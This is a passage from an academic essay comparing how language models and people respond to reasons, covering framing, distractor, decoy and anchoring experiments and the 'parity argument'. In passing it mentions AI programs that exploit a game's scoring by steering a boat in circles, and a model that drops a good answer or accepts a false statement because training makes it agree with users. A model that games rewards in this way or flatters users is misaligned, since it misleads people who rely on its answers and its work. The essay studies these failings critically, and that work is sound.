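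Borg's argument works well for someone who buys a familiar brand of detergent without reading every label. It works less well for the disease problem, because a reader who stops at "400 people will die" avoids only one subtraction, while hundreds of lives are at stake. She may be using evidence, since the deaths count against the programme, but it is hard to argue that she has considered enough of it.

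However, Borg's main claim is about what people typically do, and one bad decision in a laboratory doesn't refute it. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to reveal inconsistency, and the disease problem gives the two programmes the same average result. When the reasons are so evenly balanced, even a weak influence can decide the choice. The experiments show that wording can change such choices, but not how often it does so in daily life. Finding that out would require studying a representative sample of ordinary decisions.

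### Giving framing problems to models and people

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and gain or loss framing barely affected them. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were very sensitive to framing, more so than the people were. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

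The comparison with people depends on how Ge and colleagues measured consistency. If *p* is the share of choosers who pick a given gamble, then:

consistency = 1 − average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|

A chooser gets the top score by reversing its choice when gains become losses. Someone maximising expected payoff would do the same if the losses were real, because the gamble with the higher expected gain would have the higher expected loss if the same amounts were lost instead of won. So the measure seems to test how people and models handle gains and losses in general, including cases where the outcomes themselves differ.

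The measure also overstates the consistency of a divided group. If half the people choose each gamble in both conditions, the group scores a perfect 1, even if every person made an inconsistent pair of choices. Ge and colleagues found that people chose almost at random between explicitly described losses, so their good score may partly reflect indecision. The finding that reasoning models were more consistent than conversational ones is more reliable, because reasoning models were highly decisive and so the measure could have shown more inconsistency.

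Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, wrote four problems like the original, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. They gave six models each problem in a gain version and a loss version with the same outcomes. None of the models reasoned at length before answering, and none was among the newest. Every model chose the safe option less often in the loss version, by 27 to 79 percentage points.

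They also gave the four problems to 198 students, who could read up to four cards with further details before choosing. When students read at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time with gain wording and 49% with loss wording. But the students always saw the outbreak and fund problems first, worded as gains, and then the storm and wildfire problems, worded as losses. The gap of 19 points (calculated before rounding) may therefore be partly due to the topics or to tiredness. These figures are not enough to conclude that the models were more susceptible than the students.

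Counting choices can also hide the influence of wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tests Jev, a model for making decisions. In the original disease problem, Jev nearly always chose the certain option under either wording, but loss wording raised the probability it gave the gamble by an average of 34 percentage points. Its choices hardly changed because the certain option usually still had the higher probability. If the gamble had been slightly more attractive, the same influence could have changed many choices.

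### Whether models know the experiment

The disease problem appears in many textbooks and articles, so models' training data probably includes both the problem and its results. A model that makes the typical human choices might be influenced by the wording, or it might be reproducing the results in that data.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these explanations using gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. He gave it a textbook version of the problem and a new version about failures in an invented delivery network. Some instructions named the experiment, and others presented the problem as a routine task. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose the certain option with gain wording than with loss wording.

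| Problem | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook version | 2.0 | 61.9 |
| Invented version | 1.9 | 78.7 |

If the model had only recalled the published percentages, the effect should have been larger for the textbook problem. Bose suggests that it may have learned more generally that people in framing experiments choose differently for gains and losses, and done the same once he named the experiment. He used only one problem of each kind, so the difference between them may be due to the particular stories he chose.

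Without the experiment's name, the model chose the certain option almost every time in both wordings, as Jev did, so the small effects in the middle column don't prove that wording had no influence. Bose's results do show that naming an experiment can create a large framing effect.

Familiarity with the textbook problem can't easily explain all of Chandramouli and Gernand's results either. They never named the experiment, and their models also showed large gaps on the less familiar topics. But familiarity may explain part of the results. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read extra information, most of their remaining sensitivity came from the outbreak problem in which "400 people will die". That version is closest to the original, but it also mentions deaths most bluntly, so the experiment doesn't show which feature mattered.

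### Distractors, decoys and anchors

Irrelevant text added before a question can also influence the answer. Some psychologists have reported that people are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics question these experiments. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in models by putting short stories before moral questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Some stories were unpleasant, such as one about a foul-smelling drunk grabbing your sleeve at a station, and others were neutral, such as one about brushing out an elaborate hairdo.

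The study reports that such stories can shift moral judgements by over 30%, but that figure comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the action that followed a moral rule, in cases where the right answer was clear.

| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
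| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama lost about 20 points after a neutral story and another 9 when the story was unpleasant, so most of its decline came from having any story before a one-sentence dilemma. Qwen's shift came from the unpleasantness itself. GPT-4.1, the largest of the four, changed by about one point.

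Telling models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in Gemma and Llama. Letting a model reason first reduced the effect without removing it. In one example, Qwen's reasoning included the possibility that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate had put the user in a bad mood.

That example suggests a defence like Sher and McKenzie's. Shaw and colleagues told each story about "you" and then asked what "you" would do. If Qwen took this as a request to predict how a person would behave after an upsetting experience, the story was relevant evidence. The defence fails if Qwen understood that it had to choose what to do itself. An experimenter could find out more by asking what the person *should* do. Experimenters should also test people, since Shaw and colleagues tested only models.

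A decoy is an extra option that changes how people choose between the options they already had. Suppose Peter applies for the post Ruth is filling, with seven years' experience and no degree. Daniel has more experience and is otherwise equal to him, so Peter has no real chance. But Daniel may look stronger next to Peter, and Ruth may become more likely to choose Daniel over Helen. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

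Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for this and three related effects:

- In the repulsion effect, an inferior newcomer makes the option it resembles less popular.
- In the similarity effect, a newcomer takes choices mainly from the option it resembles.
- In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a newcomer turns it into the middle one.

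The GPT models showed all four, though the details differed from the human pattern. They were also sensitive to the other options when asked only for suggestions or for pros and cons.

Not all of these effects show a failure to respond to reasons. If Peter were as good as Daniel, managers who wanted experience would split their choices between the two men, and Daniel would lose support without anyone being irrational. The attraction effect is harder to defend, because a weaker candidate's application doesn't make Daniel better than Helen. If several applicants in a row lack degrees, though, Ruth might learn something about whom she can expect to attract.

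Bose also tested anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. On his scale, 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the estimate moved all the way to it. People score about 0.49. gpt-oss-120B scored 0 for familiar quantities and about 0.95 for invented ones, but the anchor was the only information it had about the invented ones, so relying on it may have been sensible. The model also showed no tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, which shifts people's choices by around 35 points, so on that test it responded to reasons better than people usually do.

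### Comparing wording with reasons

A framing experiment measures how much a choice changes when the reasons stay the same. By itself, this is little evidence of how much the choice would change if the reasons changed. Someone who decides every case by tossing a coin shows no framing effect, even though she doesn't respond to reasons.

Suppose an experimenter tests a group of people and two models on two versions of the disease problem, each in both wordings. In the original version, the certain programme saves 200 of the 600 people. In the other, it saves 300, which is a reason to choose it more often, because the gamble still saves only 200 on average. The table shows invented figures for how often the group and each model chose the certain programme.

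| Chooser | 200 saved, gain wording | 200 saved, loss wording | 300 saved, gain wording | 300 saved, loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 40% | 90% | 75% |
| Model A | 55% | 50% | 57% | 52% |
| Model B | 70% | 35% | 98% | 93% |

Changing the wording moves the human participants' choices by 25 points when the programme saves 200 lives and by 15 points when it saves 300, an average of 20. Saving another hundred lives moves their choices by 25 points with gain wording and 35 with loss wording, an average of 30. The corresponding averages for wording and lives saved are 5 and 2 points for Model A, and 20 and 43 points for Model B.

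On wording alone, Model A looks best, and Model B looks no better than people. But Model A hardly notices a hundred extra lives, while Model B responds to them more strongly than people do. One can combine the two averages by asking how many extra lives would move the choice as far as the wording does:

lives equivalent to the wording = 100 × (shift from wording / shift from 100 extra lives)

The answer is about 67 lives for the people, 47 for Model B and 250 for Model A. These figures are approximate because they assume that each extra life moves the choice by the same amount. Percentages near 0 or 100 can't move much further, so a careful analysis would also use a scale that allows for this, such as log-odds. The two separate figures are still needed alongside the ratio, because a chooser that barely reacts to either influence could have the same ratio as one that reacts strongly to both.

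Measuring only the response to reasons would be just as misleading. *FramingQA* (2026) tests open models on questions in law, medicine and finance, each phrased in several ways. Models with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency across phrasings. A reader who saw only their accuracy might think they used the facts reasonably well, and would miss how easily a rewording could make them fail.

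Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment comes close to measuring both quantities in real models. In some trials, the models could read up to four cards with added details such as cost, timing and the worst case. Most of these details counted against the gamble, so a model that responded to them should have chosen the safe option more often.

| Model | Gap from wording, no cards | Gap from wording, up to four cards | Safe choices with loss wording, no cards to up to four |
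|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 points | 4 points | 38% to 96% |
| GPT-4o | 41 points | 6 points | 59% to 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 points | 10 points | 28% to 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 points | 7 points | 70% to 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 points | 32 points | 5% to 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 points | 66 points | 23% to 34% |

Without the cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini look almost equally susceptible to wording. With the cards, which gave further reasons for the safe option, GPT-4.1 nearly always chose that option under both gain and loss wording. GPT-4o-mini still chose it every time under gain wording but only about a third of the time under loss wording. Llama 4 Maverick responded strongly to the cards but remained sensitive to wording.

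The last column does not isolate the models' response to reasons. The cards described outcomes as both gains and losses, which could have weakened the framing effect without adding a reason. The models also answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them. Because the cards mostly favoured the safe option, they could have narrowed the gap by pushing the models towards that option without making them any less sensitive to wording. A cleaner test would keep the format fixed and add one fact at a time, with the fact favouring the gamble in half of the trials.

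The students' results can't provide the matching figures for people, because the students chose how many cards to read. An experimenter would have to assign both the wording and the added facts at random. Even then, the figures would describe a group. If wording moves the group by 20 points, it may have made everyone slightly more likely to choose one option, or it may have reversed the choices of a fifth of them. With a model, the experimenter can repeat all four versions in fresh sessions and measure how far each influence moves that one model.

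## Does human failure excuse the same failure in models?

People miss swapped photographs, wrongly explain their own choices and choose differently when only the wording changes. Hardly anyone concludes that people can't respond to reasons, so defenders of language models ask why the same failures should count as proof against a model. Their case is the parity argument, which holds that failures that do not disqualify humans as rational agents cannot by themselves disqualify models. It has five steps:

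1. Humans are reason-responsive agents.
2. Humans fail these tests.
3. So failing these tests does not by itself rule out reason-responsiveness.
4. Models fail in the same way as humans, and no worse.
5. So models' failures do not rule out reason-responsiveness in models either.

The argument applies to critics who infer from a model's failure that it lacks an ability. Suppose a critic says the firm's model can't weigh qualifications because it recommends the man whichever record he has. Ruth does the same, so the critic must either deny that she can weigh qualifications or explain why the failure is stronger evidence of inability in the model.

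### What human failure shows

Most critics of language models grant that humans respond to reasons. The evidence comes mainly from daily life. People take umbrellas when rain is forecast and, as in Borg's airport example, turn up where they have agreed to meet. Such cases support the claim that people can and usually do respond to reasons, and one bad decision about Daniel and Helen doesn't refute it.

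Whether humans fail depends on the test. Many studies have replicated the framing effect, though one large replication found it at about half its original size. But people in one of Grassi and colleagues' experiments could later identify most of the swapped photographs they had said nothing about, and Royzman and colleagues found only one clearly dumbfounded person among 53. Human performance can't excuse a model for failing a test that people don't really fail, so evidence that people did better than they seemed to makes the model's failure harder to excuse.

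Critics can also forget that people fail at all. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) uses the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring others against an inflated picture of humans. It combines two mistakes. The first is defining a mental capacity by the form it takes in humans, such as assuming that only animals that navigate by sight could have a mental map, when a bat might build one from echoes. The second is exaggerating how well humans perform, which Buckner traces to introspection and to cultural traditions that portray human thought as dispassionate and people's motives as plain to them.

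Buckner takes the idea from research on animals. Some psychologists compared humans sitting on a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers through Plexiglas. He argues that the psychologists overlooked this difference because they assumed such conditions couldn't affect human performance.

Buckner thinks the same bias lies behind the complaint that neural networks are black boxes. People's explanations don't reliably reveal the causes of their behaviour either, and he cites split-brain patients and choice blindness as evidence. He was writing about networks that recognise images and play games, and he left language for separate treatment, but his point also applies to a critic who faults a model's explanations without asking how good Ruth's are.

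People who correct a view of humans that is too favorable can end up with one that is too bleak. Buckner writes that most people in choice-blindness experiments readily justify an option they didn't choose, but some of them may only be playing along.

We can avoid both mistakes by measuring what people do. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine established tests for AI systems, on subjects such as irony, social situations and moral permissibility. Each question had one official answer, and people agreed with it only 69.7% of the time on average. A model that scored 70% would therefore be close to the human average, though it would look poor if we assumed that people score 100%.

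However, not every disagreement was a human error. In a task about supportive language, people matched the official answers 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was officially labeled unsupportive. People rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, and they were probably right. Before excusing a model because people also fail a test, one should check that the test's official answers are correct.

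If humans respond to reasons and also fail these tests, it follows strictly that failing them does not rule out responding to reasons. But a failure can still be evidence. Suppose that 30% of agents that respond to reasons fail a certain framing test, along with 90% of agents that don't. If we began by thinking it equally likely that a model does or doesn't respond to reasons, then after it fails the test:

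P(responds | fails) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.25

The failure halves the probability that the model responds to reasons. The human example shows only that the failure rate for agents that respond to reasons, 30% here, isn't zero. How much a failure should count also depends on the failure rate for agents that don't. That rate is hard to measure, because researchers would need systems that plainly don't respond to reasons but can still take the test.

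### Testing people and models under matched conditions

Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which means doing as well as people, from human-like performance, which means making similar errors and being unsure in similar cases. The fourth step of the parity argument draws on both ideas, since it requires models to fail no worse than people and in the same way.

The experiments don't always support that claim. Conversational models were more sensitive to gain and loss framing than people were, while reasoning models were barely affected. Models rarely seem to run out of reasons when challenged on moral verdicts, though people sometimes do. Shaw and colleagues' study of irrelevant stories has no human results for comparison. Anyone who uses the parity argument therefore has to say which failure and which models it covers.

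Even when people and models have both taken a test, comparing their results means little unless they took it under comparable conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics and child psychology the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies apparently know that things fall, but they have too little control of their hands to show it, and they drop their toys as though they didn't know. When psychologists showed them an object floating without support, they stared at it longer than at a supported one, as if surprised.

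Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without assuming that a model knows anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence by panicking. They complain that researchers regularly ask whether a model succeeded without competence, but seldom whether it failed despite having it.

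They see this as a sign of anthropocentric bias, which for them means judging models by human standards without adequate justification and refusing to accept that genuine competence could differ substantially from ours. Anthropofabulation, which Buckner counts as a form of anthropocentrism, goes further and holds other systems to standards that humans themselves don't meet. Millière and Rathkopf describe two other forms of anthropocentric bias:

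- Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a model that fails a test of some capacity must lack that capacity, when something else may have caused the failure.
- Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a model that succeeds by a different method from ours can't be genuinely competent.

Some obstacles affect models but not people. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) give the example of adding large numbers. Models read text in chunks, and a common number such as 100 may be a single chunk, which makes a sum like 100100100 + 999999 harder to work out. Models do much better when researchers reduce this problem, so their poor results came partly from how they read numbers.

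Millière and Rathkopf's best example of unmatched conditions concerns grammar. In the sentence "The files that the manager whom the applicants like keeps are old," each verb has to agree with its own subject, so a reader must keep track of the files and the manager across the words in between. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models on difficult sentences with this kind of nesting. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no preparation. In 2023, he gave models the same task with a few examples in the prompt.

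| Comparison | Preparation for people | Preparation for models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakretz and colleagues | Instructions, training and feedback | None | People did better |
| Lampinen's rerun | The same | A few examples in the prompt | Models did as well as people or better |

The examples more likely showed the models what the task was, as the training had done for people, than taught them something they had lacked. A few sentences could hardly teach English grammar from scratch, and the models also coped with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The original failure was real, but it was a poor reason to conclude that models can't follow nested grammar.

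It is often harder to tell whether an obstacle is separate from the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could match or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run. People have to count too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet while they do it.

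Defenders could make such excuses indefinitely, so there has to be a way to show that an excuse is wrong. One way is to remove the supposed obstacle and test again. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so a project Firestone describes taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

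Firestone's example for machines is a test of whether two simple shapes are the same. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks, which were not language models, and all performed at or near chance. People learned one of the problems from six examples, while the best network on that problem was not significantly above chance after a million. The people and the networks chose between the same two answers, and the researchers had ruled out differences in eyesight. Firestone concludes that the difference was deep, though it applied to those networks and not to machines in general.

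### Which failures can conditions excuse?

Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary if it worsens performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity in question. Huckleberry Finn's case suggests that explaining a choice is a separate ability from choosing for a reason. A test that asks for explanations therefore adds an auxiliary demand, and failing it is fairly easy to excuse in both people and models.

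Framing effects are harder to excuse, because disregarding mere wording is part of responding to reasons. It is also harder to excuse a model that abandons a good answer because a user dislikes it, since giving an opinion more weight than it deserves is a way of responding badly to reasons.

Even so, someone may have the capacity but be unable to use it in the circumstances. People in *Constructed Criteria* stopped discriminating once they committed to hiring criteria in advance. Irrelevant stories affected models less when Shaw and colleagues let them reason before answering. The firm could test its own model by having it set the weights for experience and education before it sees any names. If the model then treats Daniel and Helen fairly, the earlier failure was partly due to the procedure, but if it still favours men, the procedure doesn't excuse it.

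### Standards that flatter models

Uneven conditions can also make models look better than they are. In a reply to Jennifer Hu and colleagues about how to test models' grammar, the linguist Evelina Leivada and colleagues argued that applying different standards to people and models leads researchers to overestimate the models.

Methods for testing grammar show how this could happen. A researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or she can check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Michael Frank found that checking the probabilities often gives better results. Millière and Rathkopf consider it the more valid method, since a model can track grammar without being able to make explicit judgements about it.

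But researchers can't measure such probabilities directly in people. If they compare the models' probabilities with people's spoken or written judgements, only the people face the extra demand. Several comparisons between humans and models have a similar imbalance. For example, Wu's models had a written record of their choices that the online workers lacked, and GPT-4o received training in reporting preferences that people didn't.

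The best reply to Leivada and colleagues is to accept the demand for equal standards and apply it in both directions. Researchers should give people and models the same test where possible, and otherwise choose a measure that fits the claim. A model's probabilities are good evidence that it tracks subject–verb agreement, but not that it can judge sentences as well as people do, which it can only show by answering the question.

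This objection doesn't refute the parity argument, but it makes the argument harder to use. Someone who claims that models do no worse than people can't rely on a comparison that gives the models every advantage.

### Similar failures with different causes

In *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026) criticises an argument similar to the parity argument. Its defenders say that we can't object to using words like "reasoning" or "belief" for machines on the grounds that models report their states unreliably, because humans do too. Hullman calls this bad logic because it equates human and model reports on the grounds that both are imperfect, although we have no solid reason to think that similar processes produce them.

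A system that Buckner describes illustrates her point. Its developers recorded people explaining their moves in Frogger, a video game, and trained a program to match those explanations to similar moves by a game-playing network. The program could then give a human-sounding reason for each of the network's moves. The developers conceded that the features mentioned in these explanations had no direct causal link to the features that had caused the moves. People still preferred these explanations to more accurate ones.

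The explanations might read just like a human player's confabulations, but the program took its words from people who had played the game. The resemblance wouldn't show that it had reasoned about the game as they had. Language models also learn from vast amounts of human explanation, so their mistakes could resemble ours for a similar reason.

Hullman's objection refutes the argument that models must reason because they misreport themselves as people do. The parity argument concludes only that this misreporting doesn't prove models can't reason. That conclusion doesn't require the underlying processes to be alike.

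Still, her objection weakens the claim that models fail "in the same way". The cause of a person's failure often excuses it. Someone who accepts the wrong photograph in the card trick has good evidence that it is the one she pointed to. If a model accepts a false statement about its choice because training has made it agree with users, its mistake is similar but it doesn't have that kind of excuse.

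The best reply is that a different cause may or may not be a worse one, so researchers have to find out what it is. Millière and Rathkopf's account of mechanistic chauvinism helps here. A model might add numbers by a method no human uses. It can still add if the method works for new numbers, but not if it has only memorised a list of sums, because it will fail on any sum that isn't listed. The important question is how far the method generalises. Researchers can likewise test whether a model's recommendations follow the candidates' qualifications across new cases, even if it compares the candidates very differently from Ruth.

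Hullman also argues that we understand words like "reasoning" partly because we notice in ourselves a difference between really thinking and only going through the motions. In a comment under her post, she says that people needn't stop using these words for machines where they are helpful, but that this use awkwardly separates the outputs from the experience that gave the words their meaning.

She may be right about how we come to understand these words. But feeling that one has reasoned is a poor guide to whether one has. People in the card trick explained choices they hadn't made as confidently as those they had. The fire officer apparently responded to good reasons but credited a sixth sense. Genuine reasoning may still require experience, in which case a model without experience wouldn't reason however well it did on these tests. But then its lack of experience would disqualify it, rather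 than its failures on the tests, so critics would need to argue about experience instead.

### Whether reasons guide models at all

If Keshet is right, comparing models' errors with people's is irrelevant. He distinguishes states that have meaning for the system itself from states that have meaning only because people interpret them. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because the reading has no meaning for the thermometer. If models are like thermometers, a model's bad recommendation is a different kind of failure from Ruth's, and her example can't excuse it.

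Keshet considers the objection that free will requires only a mechanism that responds to reasons, as in Fischer and Ravizza's account. He says that his view is compatible with theirs, but that models fail to meet even this condition. He thinks that statistical correlations govern models' behaviour, and that models neither evaluate reasons nor recognise them as reasons, even when they write out their reasoning. He says that such models may generate several solutions and select the most frequent or consistent one, but that they don't endorse it as their own conclusion.

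One can reply that a system could be governed by statistical correlations and also respond to reasons, because these may be descriptions of it at different levels. Electrical and chemical signals govern what happens in Ruth's brain, but that doesn't show that she never weighs qualifications. Whether a system responds to reasons depends on how its lower-level processes are organised.

Training on examples can also produce something more general than a record of correlations. Millière and Rathkopf discuss networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers found that a network had formed a general method for these sums, although memorised answers interfered with it for a while. Adding numbers is much simpler than weighing reasons, but the example shows that knowing a network learned from patterns in data isn't enough to tell what it learned.

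Keshet also suggests that a model might say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. This is an illustration, not an experimental result. A researcher could test it by showing a model both answers and asking it to resolve the conflict. Arguing both sides isn't enough to show that someone ignores reasons, since barristers can argue either side of a case and still respond to reasons.

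These replies challenge Keshet's claim that models can't respond to reasons, but they don't prove that models do. The parity argument works only against critics who rely on models failing tests, so it doesn't refute Keshet, who doesn't rely on those failures. On his view, a model that never showed a framing effect and always explained itself accurately could still lack any states that were meaningful to it.

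### Removing an objection is not positive evidence

Even if all five steps are correct, the argument doesn't show that any model responds to reasons. If a former employer withdraws a complaint about Daniel, Ruth has one fewer reason to reject him, but she hasn't learned that he can do the job.

We excuse people's failures partly because we have other evidence that they respond to reasons. We have seen them change their plans when circumstances change and give up beliefs when they learn better. To excuse a model's failures in the same way, we would need evidence from its own behavior rather than from human performance on the same test. One example is a record of changing its recommendations when candidates' qualifications change and keeping them when only the names change.

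Excusing a failure can also weaken the evidence that a success would provide. If agents that respond to reasons fail a test exactly as often as agents that don't, then neither passing nor failing it is evidence about whether a model responds to reasons. A defender who dismisses models' failures on these grounds can't cite their successes as evidence.

Success can also come from something other than the ability being tested. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues to the right answer that his owner gave unconsciously. A model trained on descriptions of a famous experiment may likewise give the accepted answer without working it out.

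Human confabulation doesn't answer the separate complaint that a model's explanation is poor evidence of what produced its answer, though defenders of models sometimes cite it in reply. If people's explanations are also unreliable, we have a reason to trust them less, but no reason to trust models' explanations more. A firm that wants to know whether sex affected a recommendation still needs to swap the names, even if Ruth couldn't have told it either.

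### Running the argument backwards

A sceptic can accept that people and models fail alike and draw the opposite conclusion:

1. A system that fails these tests does not respond to reasons.
2. Humans fail these tests.
3. So humans do not respond to reasons.

This argument is as valid as the original. Both judge the same failure in the same way whether it occurs in humans or models, but the defender is more confident that people respond to reasons, while the sceptic is more confident that such failures rule out responding to reasons. Which argument to accept depends on the evidence for each of these claims.

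The sceptic's argument is weak in this extreme form. When Tversky and Kahneman combined the bets that had misled most people, everyone who saw the combined version chose the better one. People who couldn't respond to reasons would be unlikely to do that. The sceptic also hopes to change readers' minds by citing experiments, which makes little sense unless some readers can respond to evidence.

The evidence much better supports a milder conclusion, that people respond to reasons less reliably than they think. Most of those who missed every swapped photograph believed they would have noticed, and Ruth would be surprised to learn what had tipped her decision. Buckner welcomes this use of the comparison and suggests treating neural networks as an unflattering mirror that shows us our own faults more clearly.

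Buckner's example comes from video games. Critics fault programs that earn points in ways their designers never intended, such as steering a boat in endless circles. But human players of Fallout 4 have spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling statues because each one earned them a few experience points. Buckner points out that we blame the game's design for this rather than conclude that the players lack genuine rationality.

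The milder conclusion does not refute the parity argument, but it makes parity with humans less impressive. If people often let wording or a candidate's sex decide a close case, a model could do as well as they do and still be a poor judge of Daniel and Helen.

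## Which standard of reason-responsiveness is fair

Suppose the firm wants its model to shortlist applicants, and Ruth's colleagues disagree about what standard it should have to meet before they use it. One wants the model to know what drives its recommendations. Another cares only whether the recommendations follow the applicants' qualifications. A third wants it to improve when people object, and a fourth wants it to stick to the reasons it gives. Philosophers or psychologists have defended each of these as a standard for people. Ruth meets some and fails others, so whether the model falls short of her depends partly on which standard the firm adopts.

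### Knowing what moved one

In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, a summary of his 2015 book, Doris discusses what he calls morally responsible agency, roughly the kind of self-direction that makes praise and blame appropriate. He uses "reflectivism" for the view that people exercise this agency by consciously reflecting on what to do, and that their reflection must be accurate. On this view, someone choosing a flat should know which of her desires bear on the choice, decide based on them and act on her decision. Doris cites Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman among the view's defenders. He also cites Valerie Tiberius, who argues that a person who doesn't know her deepest motivations lacks something she needs to deliberate well.

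People often seem to fall short of this. Being listed first on a ballot paper can gain a candidate several percentage points, but nobody gives that as their reason for voting for someone. Doris calls such an influence a defeater, meaning a cause of people's behaviour that they wouldn't accept as a reason for it if they knew about it. Temptation is different because a man who eats a doughnut against his better judgement knows what he likes about it, whereas ballot order bypasses the voter's judgement.

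Doris builds a sceptical argument on such cases. If a defeater produced an action, the person didn't exercise agency in it. We should therefore credit her with agency only if we can confidently rule out defeaters, and for any particular action we apparently can't. The sceptic doesn't need to know how common defeaters are, only that they are a real possibility. How confident we have to be depends on the moral stakes, since we might wrong someone by blaming her for something a defeater produced. Small influences matter too. Taking aspirin regularly has a correlation of only 0.02 with avoiding a heart attack, but it still saves some lives, and several small influences on a vote could add up.

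Doris avoids the sceptical conclusion by dropping the demand for accurate self-knowledge. If someone hurts your feelings out of cruelty while believing he is only being honest, you can still blame him, because he did what he really wanted to do. A reflectivist could reply that agency is an ideal that people rarely achieve. Doris accepts that this position is defensible, but it would make much of our ordinary praise and blame a mistake.

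Humans partly meet the standard. The people who chose between rental homes described their own priorities well, while Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied that position had affected their choices. GPT-4o could report preferences it had learned, especially after training, but other models were poor at predicting their own general tendencies. If the firm required complete accuracy, it would have to disqualify both Ruth and the model.

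The main objection is that someone can respond to a reason without knowing that they are, as Huckleberry Finn did. Doris goes further and argues that ignorance about oneself can help. In one study, married people put their chance of divorce at 10% on average, and the most common answer was zero, though scientific estimates are often between 40% and 60%. Doris speculates that couples who believe they can control how their marriage turns out will work harder at it. But the couples' illusion is about their prospects, and it is hard to see how Ruth's ignorance of why she rejected Helen would make her a better manager.

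### Choosing in the right pattern

Fischer and Ravizza's test sets such a standard because it ignores what an agent says about her choices. Borg's claim that people typically act for the reasons they have is also more about what people do than how well they explain it. By this standard, Ruth's choices should change when the candidates' relevant qualifications change, and stay the same when only their names change.

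We can't rerun Ruth's choices, but we can watch her for years. Doris compares this to medicine, where a doctor may take a patient's history or keep him overnight because a single observation shows too little. If a person's thoughts, explanations and behaviour consistently fit a value, the best explanation is usually that she holds it, not that a long run of defeaters happened to push her the same way. Doris thinks that in such a case we can stop treating defeaters as a serious possibility.

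His reply works better against random influences than against systematic ones. If Ruth favours men only in close contests, most of her record will look sensible. To find the bias, an observer would have to pick out those contests and compare how men and women fared in them.

Most people seem to meet this standard most of the time and to lapse when the reasons are evenly balanced. Models vary widely. Wording options as gains or losses barely affected the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested, while GPT-4o-mini remained very sensitive to wording even after reading further details that favoured one option.

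An experimenter can at least rerun a model's choices, but a changed choice may be noise. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and that even deleting a comma can change its answer. Suppose the firm tests 100 pairs of files, and the model picks a different record in 12 pairs when the names are swapped and in 9 when only a comma is deleted. Most of the 12 changes could then be noise. But noise should favour women about as often as men, so if the model picked the man both times in 11 of the 12 pairs, the firm would still have good evidence of bias.

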